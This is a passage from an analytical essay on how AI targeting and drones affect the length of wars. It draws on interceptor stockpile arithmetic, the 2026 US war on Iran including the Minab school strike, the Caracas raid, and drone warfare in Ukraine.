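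A missile exchange might nevertheless bring some wars to an early end. Scharre noted that a country much weaker than its opponent usually gives way. Governments can count each other's ships and aircraft before a war, but they cannot easily compare software, so each may believe it would win. Ten hours of fighting could show them which side was stronger. A government that had lost most of its fleet and air force might then accept modest terms, such as giving up a disputed island, though probably not its own removal.

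### When hyperwar might arrive

Scharre guessed that hyperwar is 30 or 40 years away. Over the first five to ten years, he expected faster targeting and more drones with somewhat more autonomy. After 15 to 20 years, armed forces might use small swarms. Machines would run the fighting on a large scale only after that.

Scharre estimated that the US military is, charitably, five years behind the leading AI companies, and perhaps ten. The military is slow to buy the technology and even slower to reorganise around it. He gave the example of the Air Force, where the people who fly drones from the ground wear flight suits and call themselves pilots. The Army, which cares less about pilots, automated take-off and landing earlier, on almost the same aircraft.

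Scharre's views on AI had changed more than his views on armies. He said some things he had expected by 2040 were already happening. But in 2022 he had also estimated that a faster-paced battlefield with autonomous swarms was 15 to 20 years away, in an interview Schneider published as *AI and the Future of War*.

Forecasts from late 2026 give much earlier dates, though they concern AI in general. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google's AI company DeepMind, gave a 65% chance that "minimal" artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do the mental work most people can, would exist before 2028, according to Digg (November 2026). The researcher Ege Erdil, in a debate published by Dwarkesh Patel (November 2026), put the full automation of work at around 2040. Adding Scharre's lag of five to ten years gives a date in the 2030s on Legg's forecast and between 2045 and 2050 on Erdil's. Scharre's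 own estimate of 2055 to 2065 now looks late, especially as a major war could push armed forces to change faster than in peacetime. But a lag in adopting software may be a poor guide to how long it takes to build thousands of drones and learn to fight with them.

An earlier date would change the size of the exchange more than its length. A hyperwar in 2035 would involve fewer drones than one in 2060, because factories would have had less time to build them. Planning and finding targets would be close to instant in both. The missiles of 2035 would mostly be models in production or testing today, and most warships would still have their current launch tubes. American engineers flew the X-51A between 2010 and 2013, and its successors were still in development more than ten years later. Today's flight and reloading times will therefore apply more closely to an early hyperwar. A later one is more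 likely to involve faster missiles and reloading at sea, which could make the exchange quite different from the one Scharre described.

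## The twelve-day war of June 2025 and the supply of missiles

Scharre's ten hours cover a single exchange of missiles. In June 2025 Israel and Iran attacked each other with aircraft and missiles for twelve days, and the defenders used interceptors far faster than factories could replace them.

### The course of the war

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June, striking air defences, missile bases, nuclear sites and senior commanders. Within about four days, its air force claimed to have full control of Iran's airspace and to have destroyed 120 mobile missile launchers, according to *Shallow Ramparts* (2025) from FPRI, a think tank in Philadelphia.

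Part of this speed came from earlier strikes. Israel had hit the radar of one of Iran's best air defence batteries in April 2024 and had reportedly destroyed the others that October. The remaining defences were slow to respond. Their early-warning radars were poorly connected to the radars that guided the missiles, so crews lost time passing each target from one to the other.

Iran fired about 550 ballistic missiles at Israel during the war. Israel's government had counted about 370 of them by 16 June, so the rate fell from more than 90 a day over the first four days to about 22 a day over the other eight. Iran still had missiles, but it kept many of them in tunnels, and Israeli aircraft bombed the entrances and hit the launchers that came out. None of Iran's 22 waves was as large as its October 2024 attack.

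On 22 June American B-2 bombers struck two Iranian nuclear sites, Fordow and Natanz, after flying about 18 hours from Missouri, and a submarine fired Tomahawk cruise missiles at a third, Isfahan. Iran fired at an American air base in Qatar the next day, and a ceasefire began on 24 June. Israel had won control of the air within days, but Iran's government survived, and a larger war began eight months later.

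### What the defenders used

The United States fired more than 150 THAAD interceptors, which stop ballistic missiles at high altitude, and about 80 SM-3s, which do the same job from ships. CSIS's *The Depleting Missile Defense Interceptor Inventory* compares these numbers with total deliveries. The US military had received 534 THAAD interceptors, so it used about 28% of them in twelve days. Other reports put the number fired nearer 100, or 19%. The 80 SM-3s were about 16% of the 506 that the military expected to have received by the end of 2025. FPRI estimates that the military fired between a quarter and a third of the SM-3s it still had in stock, a higher share because it had already used or retired some.

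A THAAD battery has six launchers with eight interceptors each, so the two batteries in Israel could fire 96 before reloading. They fired 150, which took 54 from the roughly 150 spares. Refilling both batteries would take the remaining 96, leaving the US Army with eight full batteries and no reserve.

Replacement looked slow. The budget documents of June 2025 showed that American forces had received no THAAD interceptors since July 2023 and were due none until April 2027. The Pentagon asked for only 37 more in its 2026 budget, and at that rate replacing 150 would take about four years.

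Israel publishes no figures for its own interceptors. FPRI counted 34 launches of the Arrow-3, Israel's highest-flying interceptor, in one photographer's videos, and estimated with low confidence that Israel launched 131 during the whole war. American officials indicated that Israel was running low on interceptors by the end and rationing those it had left.

Shortages alone probably did not end this war. At an average of 12 or 13 a day, the remaining THAAD interceptors would have lasted another month if the Army had been willing to strip every other battery. Israel's own interceptors might have run out sooner. But the ceasefire came straight after the American strikes, with Washington pressing for it, and by then Iran was firing far fewer missiles than at the start.

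### How long a stock lasts

If a force uses a weapon faster than it receives new ones, its stock lasts

days of fighting = stock / (daily use − daily deliveries)

Suppose a country has 600 interceptors, uses 50 a day and receives 10 a month, or a third of one a day. Its stock lasts about twelve days (600 / 49.67). Tripling deliveries to 30 a month adds only four hours. To make the stock last twice as long through deliveries alone, factories would have to supply about 25 a day, or about 75 times the original rate. Starting with twice the stock or using half as many a day would also make it last about twice as long. In a short war, production therefore matters mainly through the stock it has built up beforehand.

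Daily use rarely stays constant, though. Suppose that use starts at 50 a day and falls by a tenth each day because the enemy is losing launchers. However long the war lasts, the total can't exceed

50 / (1 − 0.9) = 500

and the 600 interceptors never run out. If use falls by only a twentieth each day, they run out after about 18 days. So a side that finds enemy launchers quickly also saves its own interceptors, and AI could help with that. Iran's missile fire fell by about three quarters between the first four days of the June war and the rest. In 2026 it fell even faster. According to CSIS's *Last Rounds?*, Iran fired 500 ballistic missiles and more than 2,000 drones in the first four days of that war, and after a week its missile launches were down by 90%.

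### Stocks and production in the 2026 war

American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the 39-day first phase of the war that began on 28 February 2026. The Pentagon keeps its missile stocks secret, but CSIS estimates them from budget documents, delivery schedules and reported use. The table combines CSIS's estimates, as given by Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) and Stars and Stripes (2026), with Tomahawk stocks from the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Munitions Crisis* (2026). Most of the production rates come from Park's *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory*, a CSIS study.

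| | Patriot interceptors | THAAD interceptors | Tomahawk cruise missiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock before the war | About 2,330 | About 360, later revised to 452 | About 3,000 |
| Used in the first 39 days | 1,060–1,430 | 190–290 | More than 1,000 |
| Left in July or August | 759–827 | 234–278 | About 2,000 |
| Recent production per year | About 650, half for allies | 96 | Under 200 |
| Planned production per year | 2,000 by 2030 | 400 | More than 1,000 |

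The THAAD figures show how uncertain such estimates are. The April estimate was that up to 290 interceptors were used in the first 39 days of the war. The July figures imply that the stock had fallen by only 174 to 218 since the war began, even though fighting had resumed. Either the April estimate was too high or new deliveries replaced some of the interceptors used.

By November the United States had used about two-thirds of its pre-war Patriots, half its THAAD interceptors and a third of its Tomahawks, according to a CSIS report summarised in J News Network's *Iran war drained key U.S. missile stockpiles and created a range problem* (2026). It had also used about a third of its JASSMs, which are air-launched cruise missiles.

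By the formula, the American stock of Patriot interceptors would have lasted 65 to 89 days, longer than the June war. The United States used an average of 27 to 37 a day during the 39 days and received about one a day. If factories had already been making 2,000 a year, all for American forces, the stock would have lasted only 10 to 19 days longer. The opening pace was much higher than the average. If American Patriots alone had faced 125 ballistic missiles a day and fired two interceptors at each, the stock would have run out in nine days.

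### Whether the shortage limited the fighting

Officials and analysts disagree about how much the shortage mattered. The Pentagon's inspector general confirmed a munitions shortfall and put the cost of the war up to 30 June at $33.4 billion, including $22.3 billion for munitions, according to Al-Monitor's *US military confirms Iran war has led to munitions shortfall* (2026). The Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, had said in a July statement quoted by KQ2 that the military "has everything it needs". *Last Rounds?* found that the United States had enough missiles for any plausible scenario against Iran, and that the danger lay in a later war, above all with China. But CFR cites reports that President Donald Trump called off a major attack on Iran in July because of a shortage of interceptors.

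These accounts can be reconciled because governments usually keep some interceptors in reserve for other enemies, so the formula should use the total stock minus that reserve. If the United States had refused to go below 1,000 Patriots, its usable supply would have lasted 37 to 51 days instead of 65 to 89. A shortage can therefore hold back an attack while hundreds of interceptors remain, and that is probably the strongest effect supply had on the American side in either war.

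The supply of interceptors would matter sooner in a war with China. The conservative Heritage Foundation's *Theater Missile Defense Inventory* estimates that American interceptors would run out within the first few days if China fired even a fraction of its missiles at US bases.

### Why faster targeting empties stocks sooner

The number of weapons an attacker uses each day is the number of targets it strikes multiplied by the weapons needed for each. AI raises the number of targets struck. The historian Eliot Cohen writes in the introduction to Jones and Daniels's *War and the Modern Battlefield* (2025) that automatic target recognition and data processing let Israel carry out vastly more strikes in Gaza and Lebanon than it otherwise could have.

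Suppose an attacker has 3,000 cruise missiles and uses one per target. At 100 targets a day they last 30 days, and at 500 a day they last six. If the enemy has only 2,500 targets worth a cruise missile, the faster attacker finishes on the fifth day with 500 missiles left and loses nothing by firing faster. If the enemy has 5,000 such targets, the faster attacker runs out on the sixth day with 2,000 still to hit. The slower attacker would also hit only 3,000 targets, but would still have missiles on the 29th day to use against launchers that had just come out of hiding.

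The United States avoided running out of long-range missiles in 2026 by switching to guided bombs, which aircraft could drop from close range once Iran's air defences were gone. At one missile per target, its roughly 2,100 Tomahawks and JASSMs would account for only about a sixth of the 13,000 targets. A JASSM costs $2.6 million, while a bomb of the same explosive weight with a guidance kit costs less than $100,000, and the United States has plenty of them. But most of these cheaper weapons have ranges under 300 miles (Fletcher, 2026, *US missile shortages create a range problem, report shows*). An attacker that can't destroy the enemy's air defences before its long-range missiles run out has to risk its aircraft or slow down.

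### Cheap weapons and faster factories

The shortage is limited to a few expensive, complicated weapons, so one obvious answer is to build simpler ones. *Out of Ammo*, a CFR report (Doshi, Dumbacher and colleagues, 2026), calls for the United States to do this within two years. The best evidence that this can work comes from Ukraine, which had a few hundred drones at the start of its war with Russia and now makes millions a year.

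The United States has copied Iran's Shahed drone. The American version, LUCAS, flies about 500 miles and costs $35,000, so 74 of them cost about as much as one JASSM cruise missile. But each LUCAS carries a 40-pound warhead, while a JASSM carries a 1,000-pound one, and even 74 hits may not break through a thick bunker roof. At the Shahed's speed, a 500-mile flight also takes more than four hours. An attacker who relies on cheap drones would have a supply that lasts longer but would spend more time waiting for each wave to arrive.

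American forces used some LUCAS drones against Iran but did not have enough to match Iran's salvos. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements to buy 10,000 low-cost cruise missiles, according to Small Wars Journal's *Part 4* (2026).

Defenders have cheaper options against drones, including laser-guided rockets and small interceptor drones such as the Coyote, but nothing comparable yet exists for ballistic missiles. Park, in *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories*, found no good alternative to Patriot and THAAD on land, and most of the Navy's ships were too far away to help. Concrete shelters, spare runways and dispersed aircraft let a defender save interceptors by not shooting at some missiles. In October 2024, 32 Iranian missiles got through to Israel's Nevatim air base, and one hit an aircraft shelter directly, but by FPRI's account they damaged no aircraft.

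Most of the increase in missile production is still planned. In July the Pentagon announced a seven-year Patriot deal with Lockheed Martin worth $58.6 billion, according to Al-Monitor (2026). The Army asked for 3,203 Patriots in its 2027 budget, about 14 times the yearly average of the past decade, but Park expected the first to arrive in May 2029. Under the May 2026 schedules, THAAD stocks would return to their pre-war level by the end of 2029 and Tomahawk stocks in late 2030. JASSM stocks would recover within about a year, because the Air Force had been buying nearly 500 a year for a decade and the production line was already running at full speed.

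For JASSMs ordered in the 2027 budget, the Pentagon needs about six months to sign the contract, the manufacturer needs another 36 to deliver the first missile, and the rest of the order takes 11 more. Automation could shorten the last two stages. To run at full capacity, a factory has to hire more people and resolve shortages among its suppliers. Robots would reduce the hiring needed, but they would ease the shortages only if the suppliers automated too. Robotic manufacturing may become much faster later, but no such speedup has yet reached missile production.

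So far the quickest way to get more missiles has been to divert them from other buyers or regions. THAAD deliveries to American forces resumed well before April 2027, apparently because the manufacturer moved them ahead of foreign orders. The Pentagon also sent weapons to the Middle East from its stores in Asia and Europe. Moving weapons this way lets American forces fight one war for longer but leaves them fewer for the next, and it would not work if the fighting spread to all three regions at once.

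A hyperwar in the next few years would therefore depend mostly on missiles that already exist, and the most advanced ones could run out within days or weeks. Ten years of building cheap drones and missiles could ease that shortage. If both sides built them, the war might well last longer, since neither would have to stop for lack of weapons.

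## The war on Iran in 2026: 1,000 targets in a day, no victory in nine months

The 2026 war on Iran is the largest test so far of how AI affects the length of a whole war. On 28 February, the first day, American forces struck more than 1,000 targets, and an Israeli attack with American help killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The air campaign left American missile stocks low, and the war continued after it ended. In early December the two sides were still fighting over the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow exit from the Persian Gulf.

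### What Maven did and what people did

Maven, which the American company Palantir builds, helped with every step of the kill chain except the attack itself. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how the system combined radar signals, satellite and drone images and electronic communications in one picture to find targets. Commanders had previously consulted eight or nine separate systems. Maven then identified the friendly unit best placed to strike and proposed a direction of attack and a weapon. After the strike, it could review the damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes.

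Maven had included Claude, Anthropic's large language model, since late 2024. Claude summarised documents, and planners could use it to list all the targets of one type, such as radar stations or senior commanders, in order of importance. Anthropic had refused to work on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and by May the Pentagon had barred the company and recruited other AI companies to replace it.

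People still decided whether to attack. By official accounts, officers reviewed every target before anyone gave the order. Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) therefore classes Claude as decision support, not as a weapon that can select targets by itself. Because people made these decisions, the war fell short of hyperwar. But an officer who receives a proposed target, weapon and plan of attack together, and can approve them with a click, may do little more than agree.

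Some of the clearest time savings came from warning aircrews rather than choosing targets. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* cites Michael Conley, the head of the US Air Force's special operations command, who credited AI with cutting the time needed to pass a warning to a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. An aircraft flying at 800 kilometres an hour covers about 270 kilometres in 20 minutes, but less than 700 metres in three seconds. Under the old system, its crew could have flown over a newly discovered missile battery before hearing about it.

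### From the first day to December

The White House counted more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days. The military reported 6,000 for the first two weeks, which suggests that the pace fell from roughly 430 targets a day to roughly 290 a day over the rest of the period. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) also gives the 13,000 figure but for the first month, apparently rounding the same 38 days.

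| Period | Targets struck | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | More than 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Rest of the first two weeks | About 5,000 | 385 |
| Next 24 days | About 7,000 | 290 |

The pace fell by more than two-thirds, although the software could still produce a new target list in minutes, so something else must have limited it. The likely reasons are that aircraft had to return for more bombs, ships had fired many of their missiles, and crews had already struck the targets analysts had known about longest.

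Pakistan arranged a ceasefire on 8 April, but talks in Islamabad failed, and on 13 April the United States began a naval blockade of Iran's ports. It lifted the blockade in June, when the two governments signed a memorandum on ending the war. Fighting resumed on 8 July, and the United States reimposed the blockade six days later.

That month Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the Middle East, told the White House that his forces had mostly exhausted their list of targets in Iran, according to an Axios report that O'Connor cites. O'Connor notes that American leaders made similar remarks during the wars in Korea and Afghanistan. Once an attacker reaches the end of its list, striking faster gains nothing. Yet Iran still had weapons, because a target list contains only what analysts have found and commanders are willing to hit.

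By late November the two sides were still exchanging strikes, though less intensely than in the spring, and talks had stalled, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026). On 3 December International Business Times' *Iran Has Stepped Up Attacks in the Strait of Hormuz* (2026) reported that Iran had disabled some commercial ships and American aircraft were striking air defence and cruise missile sites along the strait. The next day Iran's top security official called the country's seven conditions for reopening the strait non-negotiable, according to CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war*. The US military said it had destroyed two mine-laying sea drones within a week and redirected 163 vessels under the blockade.

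The strait is dangerous but not completely closed. O'Connor writes of "the few oil tankers" that still pass through it, while the US military told CBS News that in recent months it had guided out more than 4,000 ships carrying two billion barrels of crude oil. Before the war, about 20 million barrels of oil a day left the Gulf through the strait, so two billion barrels is at least three months of normal traffic.

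Iran needs very little to keep shipowners afraid. Suppose, for illustration, that it manages to hit one ship in every 180 that pass. A tanker that makes 40 passages a year then has a chance of

1 − (1 − 1/180)⁴⁰ ≈ 20%

of at least one hit during the year. If American strikes halved Iran's attacks, the tanker's risk would still be about 11%. An air force can therefore destroy most of the weapons it finds without making the strait safe for trade.

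On 4 December the war was in its 280th day, counting the ceasefire. That is twice as long as the median war between states since 1823.

### How much of the first day was due to AI

The coalition hit 152 targets on the first day of the 1991 air war. The 2026 figure is more than six times as high. This comparison best supports the case for AI, though several other things had also changed since 1991.

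First-day figures for 1991 are also given in sorties, and the coalition flew about 1,300 against those 152 targets. Several aircraft may attack one target, one aircraft with guided bombs may attack several, and a missile from a ship hits a target without a sortie. Comparing the 1,000 targets of 2026 with the 1,300 sorties of 1991 would therefore wrongly suggest that air war had slowed down.

The true increase since 1991 might be much smaller than sixfold, because "target" may not mean the same thing in both wars. Warden, who planned much of the 1991 attack, estimated about ten aim points per target. If the 152 targets had that many on average, they contained about 1,500 aim points, though the coalition did not hit all of them on the first day. On 28 February, American missiles damaged about a dozen buildings in and around one naval compound in Minab, in southern Iran. The military could have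 counted that compound as one target or a dozen.

More than nine-tenths of the bombs that the coalition dropped in 1991 were unguided, so crews often needed many of them to hit one target. By 2026 American forces used guided weapons almost exclusively, which would have let them hit more targets a day even without AI.

The attackers had also prepared for years. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that Central Command, Cooper's headquarters, keeps a list of fixed targets in Iran that the US military had built up over decades. The Decoder writes that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Both accounts could be right if the software mostly chose and ranked targets that people had listed long before. In that case, it saved time in the days before the attack, and the first day's total reflects how many aircraft and missiles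 were ready.

AI should make more difference later in a campaign, when planners have to find new targets and respond to the enemy, but this is when the pace fell. The 13,000 targets in 38 days come to about 340 a day. In 1991 the coalition struck more than 600 Iraqi army targets a day without AI, though many were single tanks or guns, and the coalition had over 2,600 aircraft and a very large staff. In 2026, AI may have let a smaller force with fewer planners keep up a pace that once required a huge force. That matters a great deal to a military, but it does not by itself make a war shorter.

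### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, a Saturday, which is a school day in Iran, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. O'Connor reports 156 dead, including 120 children. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults killed. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) gives 123 children, probably by adding three whose remains searchers never found.

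Just Security identifies the weapon as a Tomahawk cruise missile. After the first missile hit, the principal reportedly moved pupils into a prayer room and called their parents to collect them, and the second missile hit that room.

The building had once been part of the Iranian Revolutionary Guard's naval compound. By 2016 a wall separated the two, and the school had its own entrances and a sports pitch visible in satellite images. American records still listed the building as military. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an intelligence analyst flagged the change in 2019, but that the people choosing targets never saw the note because their computer systems did not share it.

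The Pentagon's software for preparing targets also displayed alerts telling users to recheck old information, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. Senior commanders bypassed these alerts for "expediency" because they were rushing to provide targets for the start of the war, according to sources in Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*.

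The Pentagon has still not published its investigation. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in July that a US official had told the Associated Press the military had evidence almost immediately that it had struck the school. President Trump first blamed Iran, and later said mistakes happen and there might never be a conclusive report. In September a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had carried out the strike, and called it a war crime because those responsible had recklessly ignored the risk of hitting civilians.

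The role of AI remains in dispute. According to Klare, officials told The New York Times in March that human error was a more likely cause than new technology. Albergotti's sources argued that AI would probably have caught the mistake, since even a search of Iranian business listings turned up the school. By September, Outlook India was reporting that Pentagon investigators had identified reliance on AI-assisted targeting as one cause, along with the old intelligence and satellite images.

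These positions are partly compatible. Maven may have worked as designed and passed on a false entry that people had written years earlier. Its users could still have relied on it too much, by assuming that somebody had recently checked every target on the screen. Only the Pentagon's records could show whether the software moved the school up the list or left it where it was.

### Why the review missed the error

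Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, blames an obsession with tempo. He calculates that at about 500 targets a day, each target got just under three minutes of consideration. But if 20 reviewers worked in parallel, each target would get nearly an hour. Albergotti says targets like the Minab compound also go through a human review 24 to 48 hours before a strike, so the reviewers were probably not working in the last few minutes before launch.

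The sources reviewers compared may matter more than how long they looked. A reviewer who opened the file would have read that the site was a naval base and seen an image of buildings beside a naval base, with nothing to contradict the old entry. Finding the mistake required comparing new satellite images with old ones or searching for the address, and hurried reviewers are likely to skip such extra checks first.

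Checking the targets would not have taken long. If the comparison and the search take 20 minutes per target, 1,000 targets require about 333 hours of work, which 42 people could finish in one eight-hour shift. Software could do much of it faster. An extra day would have been trivial in a war that has lasted nine months, and the United States itself had chosen the date of the attack.

Officials blamed Trump's push for an overwhelming opening attack, which left less time to compile the targets, and the Pentagon's earlier cuts to the staff who work on protecting civilians. AI made it practical to prepare so many targets quickly, but commanders decided to skip the checks.

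Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian deaths, told O'Connor that such deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI could speed up this kind of error. For Lewis the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards". If a database contains a certain share of false entries, then the number of mistaken strikes before someone corrects them is

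targets per day × share of false entries × days until correction

An air force that strikes 300 targets a day makes three mistakes a day if one entry in 100 in its target list is out of date. It will have made 15 mistakes if it finds the cause after five days, and 114 if it takes 38 days. Doubling the pace doubles these numbers unless it also corrects the cause twice as fast.

Lessons seem to have come slowly after Minab. Cohen reports that analysts finished the first two stages of the damage assessment within a week, but that by early July nobody had ordered the third, a review of all the intelligence on a strike. A US official replied that a separate investigation had replaced that stage. Central Command let only a handful of officers see what investigators had learned from interviews. Crews were still striking Iran while most of the people who prepared their targets could not read what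 had gone wrong. Arquilla counts nearly two dozen more schools and ten hospitals hit in the following weeks, though some of these may have had other causes, such as strikes on nearby targets.

### Whether speed was mistaken for victory

In March, Cooper said that AI tools helped American leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". The Washington Institute also cites his later claim that the United States achieved its military objectives in under 40 days by reducing Iran's ability to threaten the region. The 90% fall in Iran's missile launches within a week is good evidence for part of this claim.

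But the reduction was temporary. Iran attacked Bahrain in November, and it still attacks ships in the strait. Cooper described the result of a campaign, but Iran's government never accepted that result as the end of the war.

Steven Feldstein, a former US State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". He argued that targeting systems produce as many valuable targets as possible but do not address whether hitting them will achieve the government's goals. Arquilla calls the war another failure of strategic air power, with or without AI.

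Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, gives a reason speed might even work against victory. In British practice, a legal adviser considers whether a strike would be lawful, and a policy adviser considers whether it would be wise. The policy adviser's judgement has no fixed rules. A lawful strike may still divide an alliance or anger a country whose help is needed for a settlement. If software speeds up everything else, commanders will be tempted to hurry the policy judgement too.

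A supporter of AI targeting could reply that the fault lay in the strategy rather than the speed. The United States wanted more from Iran than bombing can usually deliver, and it sent no army to take the rest by force. In 1991 Iraq left Kuwait only after ground troops had moved in. On this view, AI targeting worked in 2026, and critics are blaming it for decisions that politicians made.

This seems right but incomplete. Maven did not set the war's aims, and producing target lists faster or slower would not have put an army on Iran's border. But an invasion would hardly have made the war short. Iran has nearly four times the area of Iraq and about 90 million people. The coalition needed five and a half months to assemble its forces for the 1991 Gulf War, and the capture of Baghdad in 2003 led to eight years of fighting.

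Anyone who gives this reply also accepts most of Feldstein's point. If the length of the war depended on its aims and the lack of troops, it did not depend on the speed of targeting. The 38 days of intense bombing make up about a seventh of the war so far. If AI had let the same force strike all 13,000 targets in a single afternoon, and everything else had gone the same way, the war would now be in its eighth month instead of its tenth.

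Arquilla's verdict is harder to accept in full, because the war is not over. Trump argues that the blockade is choking Iran's economy, so the United States needs neither a deal nor more bombing. Iran's leaders can see that the war is unpopular in America, and Trump has acknowledged that it probably contributed to the Republicans' defeat in the November elections. Each government may believe that the other will tire first, which would leave neither with much reason to settle. The blockade may yet force Iran to give way, but it will have taken months to do so, and blockades were used long before AI.

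### Why the raid on Caracas settled more

Eight weeks before the attack on Iran, the United States removed Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in a few hours. Early on 3 January 2026, American aircraft attacked air defences around the capital, Caracas, while helicopters carried special forces to the compound where Maduro was staying. The troops seized him and his wife and flew them to a warship. From there the couple went to New York to face drug charges.

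According to Georgia Tech, the US military used Claude and Maven to choose and rank targets in Venezuela as well as in Iran. Albergotti notes that current military AI is meant mostly for finding unknown or moving targets, and gives Maduro as an example. That suggests AI may have helped more in Caracas than on the first day in Iran, where most of the targets were buildings on an old list. But the raid also depended on months of work by people. American ships had been gathering in the Caribbean since the previous August, intelligence officers had followed Maduro's movements, and the troops had practised on a copy of the building.

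The raid quickly captured Maduro but did not replace the Venezuelan government, and the United States did not insist on replacing it. Delcy Rodríguez, the vice-president, took over with most of the same ministers and generals, and soon began to cooperate with Washington over oil. Because the Americans were willing to deal with this government, they did not have to defeat it. Venezuela also had no good way to hit back, whereas Iran could fire missiles at American bases and threaten a large part of the world's oil supply.

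Killing Khamenei took no longer than seizing Maduro, and the opening strikes also killed many other senior Iranian officials and commanders. The attack on Iran's leadership was much more thorough than the one in 1991, which Warden's supporters could dismiss as too small to prove anything. Iran's system of government still survived. The council of senior clerics that chooses the supreme leader under the constitution picked Khamenei's son, and lower-ranking officers replaced the dead commanders.

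The strikes may even have made it harder to end the war. They killed leaders who could have ordered a ceasefire, and the new ones had to prove themselves to a military that wanted revenge. Washington was also asking more of them than it had asked of Rodríguez, including limits on the nuclear and missile programmes that they saw as their protection against the next attack. The United States and Israel had attacked twice in nine months, so Iran's new leaders had little reason to trust that disarming would prevent a third attack.

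## Ukraine: drones, AI and a slow front

Two large armies have fought on the ground in Ukraine since Russia's full-scale invasion on 24 February 2022, whereas the United States sent no army into Iran. The armies in Ukraine have used more drones than any before them. By early December 2026 the war had lasted about 1,745 days, more than twelve times as long as the median war between states. It is the best evidence so far of what happens when both sides can find and hit targets quickly, though it is not a hyperwar, because people still fly most of the drones.

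### The front in late 2026

Volodymyr Zelensky, Ukraine's president, says the country will make 10 million drones in 2026, and Russia will probably make more than 7 million, according to NPR's *Drones buzz overhead, troops hunker underground in Ukraine's hellish kill zone* (2026). That is about 27,000 a day for Ukraine and 19,000 for Russia.

Drones also do most of the damage. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, put their share of strikes at over 95% (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*), though not every strike destroys something. In early 2025 Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI, a London think tank, estimated that small drones accounted for 60 to 70% of the Russian equipment damaged or destroyed. That share has probably risen since.

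The front is more than 700 miles (about 1,130 kilometres) long. Drones watch for movement and attack it in a band 10 to 20 miles deep on each side of the front, which soldiers call the kill zone.

Very little ground changes hands. Ukraine's army chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, puts Russia's gains in 2026 at about 1,700 square kilometres, while Russia claims 6,500 (Vivdych, 2026, *Russia took about 1,700 km² of Ukraine in 2026*). Spread along the whole front, Drapatyi's figure is an average advance of 1.5 kilometres in a year, and Russia's is just under six.

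Russia even lost ground in the autumn. The Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a Washington think tank, calculated that Russia lost a net 27 square kilometres in October, its second monthly loss in a row (Critical Threats, *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, November 1, 2026*, 2026). For November, ISW found a net Russian gain of less than 20 square kilometres, while a count in the Ukrainian press showed Ukraine winning back 88 (Костенко, *ЗСУ вдалося відвоювати у листопаді 88 км² територій*, 2026). The disagreement matters little, because even 88 square kilometres, spread along the whole front, would move it by less than 80 metres.

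The fighting is still causing heavy casualties. Ukraine's general staff says 68,104 Russian soldiers were killed or seriously wounded in November, the highest monthly figure of the war, according to *Russia lost 68,000 soldiers in November to gain 20sq km of Ukraine* (2026), an Al Jazeera report reprinted by Dominican Republic Post. Al Jazeera could not verify the number, and Ukraine has reasons to exaggerate it.

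### Why quick strikes stop movement

To break through a front, an army has to gather a large force, cross the ground in front of the enemy, and then bring up fuel, ammunition and more troops. All of this takes hours or days in places where drones can see it.

The distance a force covers between being seen and being hit is

d = v × t

where v is its speed and t is the length of the kill chain.

| Time from sighting to strike | Vehicle at 30 km/h | Soldier walking at 4 km/h |
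|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 15 km | 2 km |
| 3 minutes | 1.5 km | 200 m |
| 1 minute | 500 m | 67 m |

Suppose an armoured column starts ten kilometres from an enemy position. If the defenders need 30 minutes to strike, the column arrives before anything hits it. If they need three, the column comes under attack after 1.5 kilometres, with another 8.5 to go. The attackers may have an equally fast kill chain, but it helps them less because the defenders are sitting still in holes that are hard to find. Faster kill chains on both sides therefore make attacking harder but weaken defences much less, which can make a war longer.

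The depth of the zone adds to the problem. If a vehicle has a 10% chance of being knocked out in each kilometre, its chance of crossing n kilometres is

0.9ⁿ

On this calculation, 81% of vehicles would survive crossing a zone two kilometres deep, and 12% would survive crossing one 20 kilometres deep. Real vehicles may reduce their losses by choosing their routes and using jammers, but few armies could withstand losing close to 88 of every 100 vehicles before the battle for the position started.

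Soldiers on foot do better, but they move very slowly. Taras Myshak, a spokesman for a Ukrainian brigade, told NPR that one group took four hours to walk a kilometre because it had to hide whenever a drone came over. Moving at night is even more dangerous, since the drones' thermal cameras pick out warm bodies.

Both armies have therefore spread out and gone underground. Rob Lee, who follows the war for FPRI, told NPR that in many places Ukraine has fewer than ten soldiers per mile of front. If this were true everywhere, fewer than 7,000 soldiers would hold the forward positions along the entire line. These soldiers act mainly as spotters for drone pilots further back. Lee thinks neither side can gather a large force without being detected and fired on.

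Russia has largely replaced armoured attacks with small groups, which can easily slip through such a thin line. But they cannot hold much ground unless others follow. Konstantin Mashovets, a retired Ukrainian colonel, says they now advance only where Russia can supply a nearly continuous flow of men, and that Ukraine has become better at finding these groups. Around Dobropillya, where Russia attacks most, ISW counted 17 assaults a day in late November, down from 30 in October.

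### Biddle on dispersal, cover and depth

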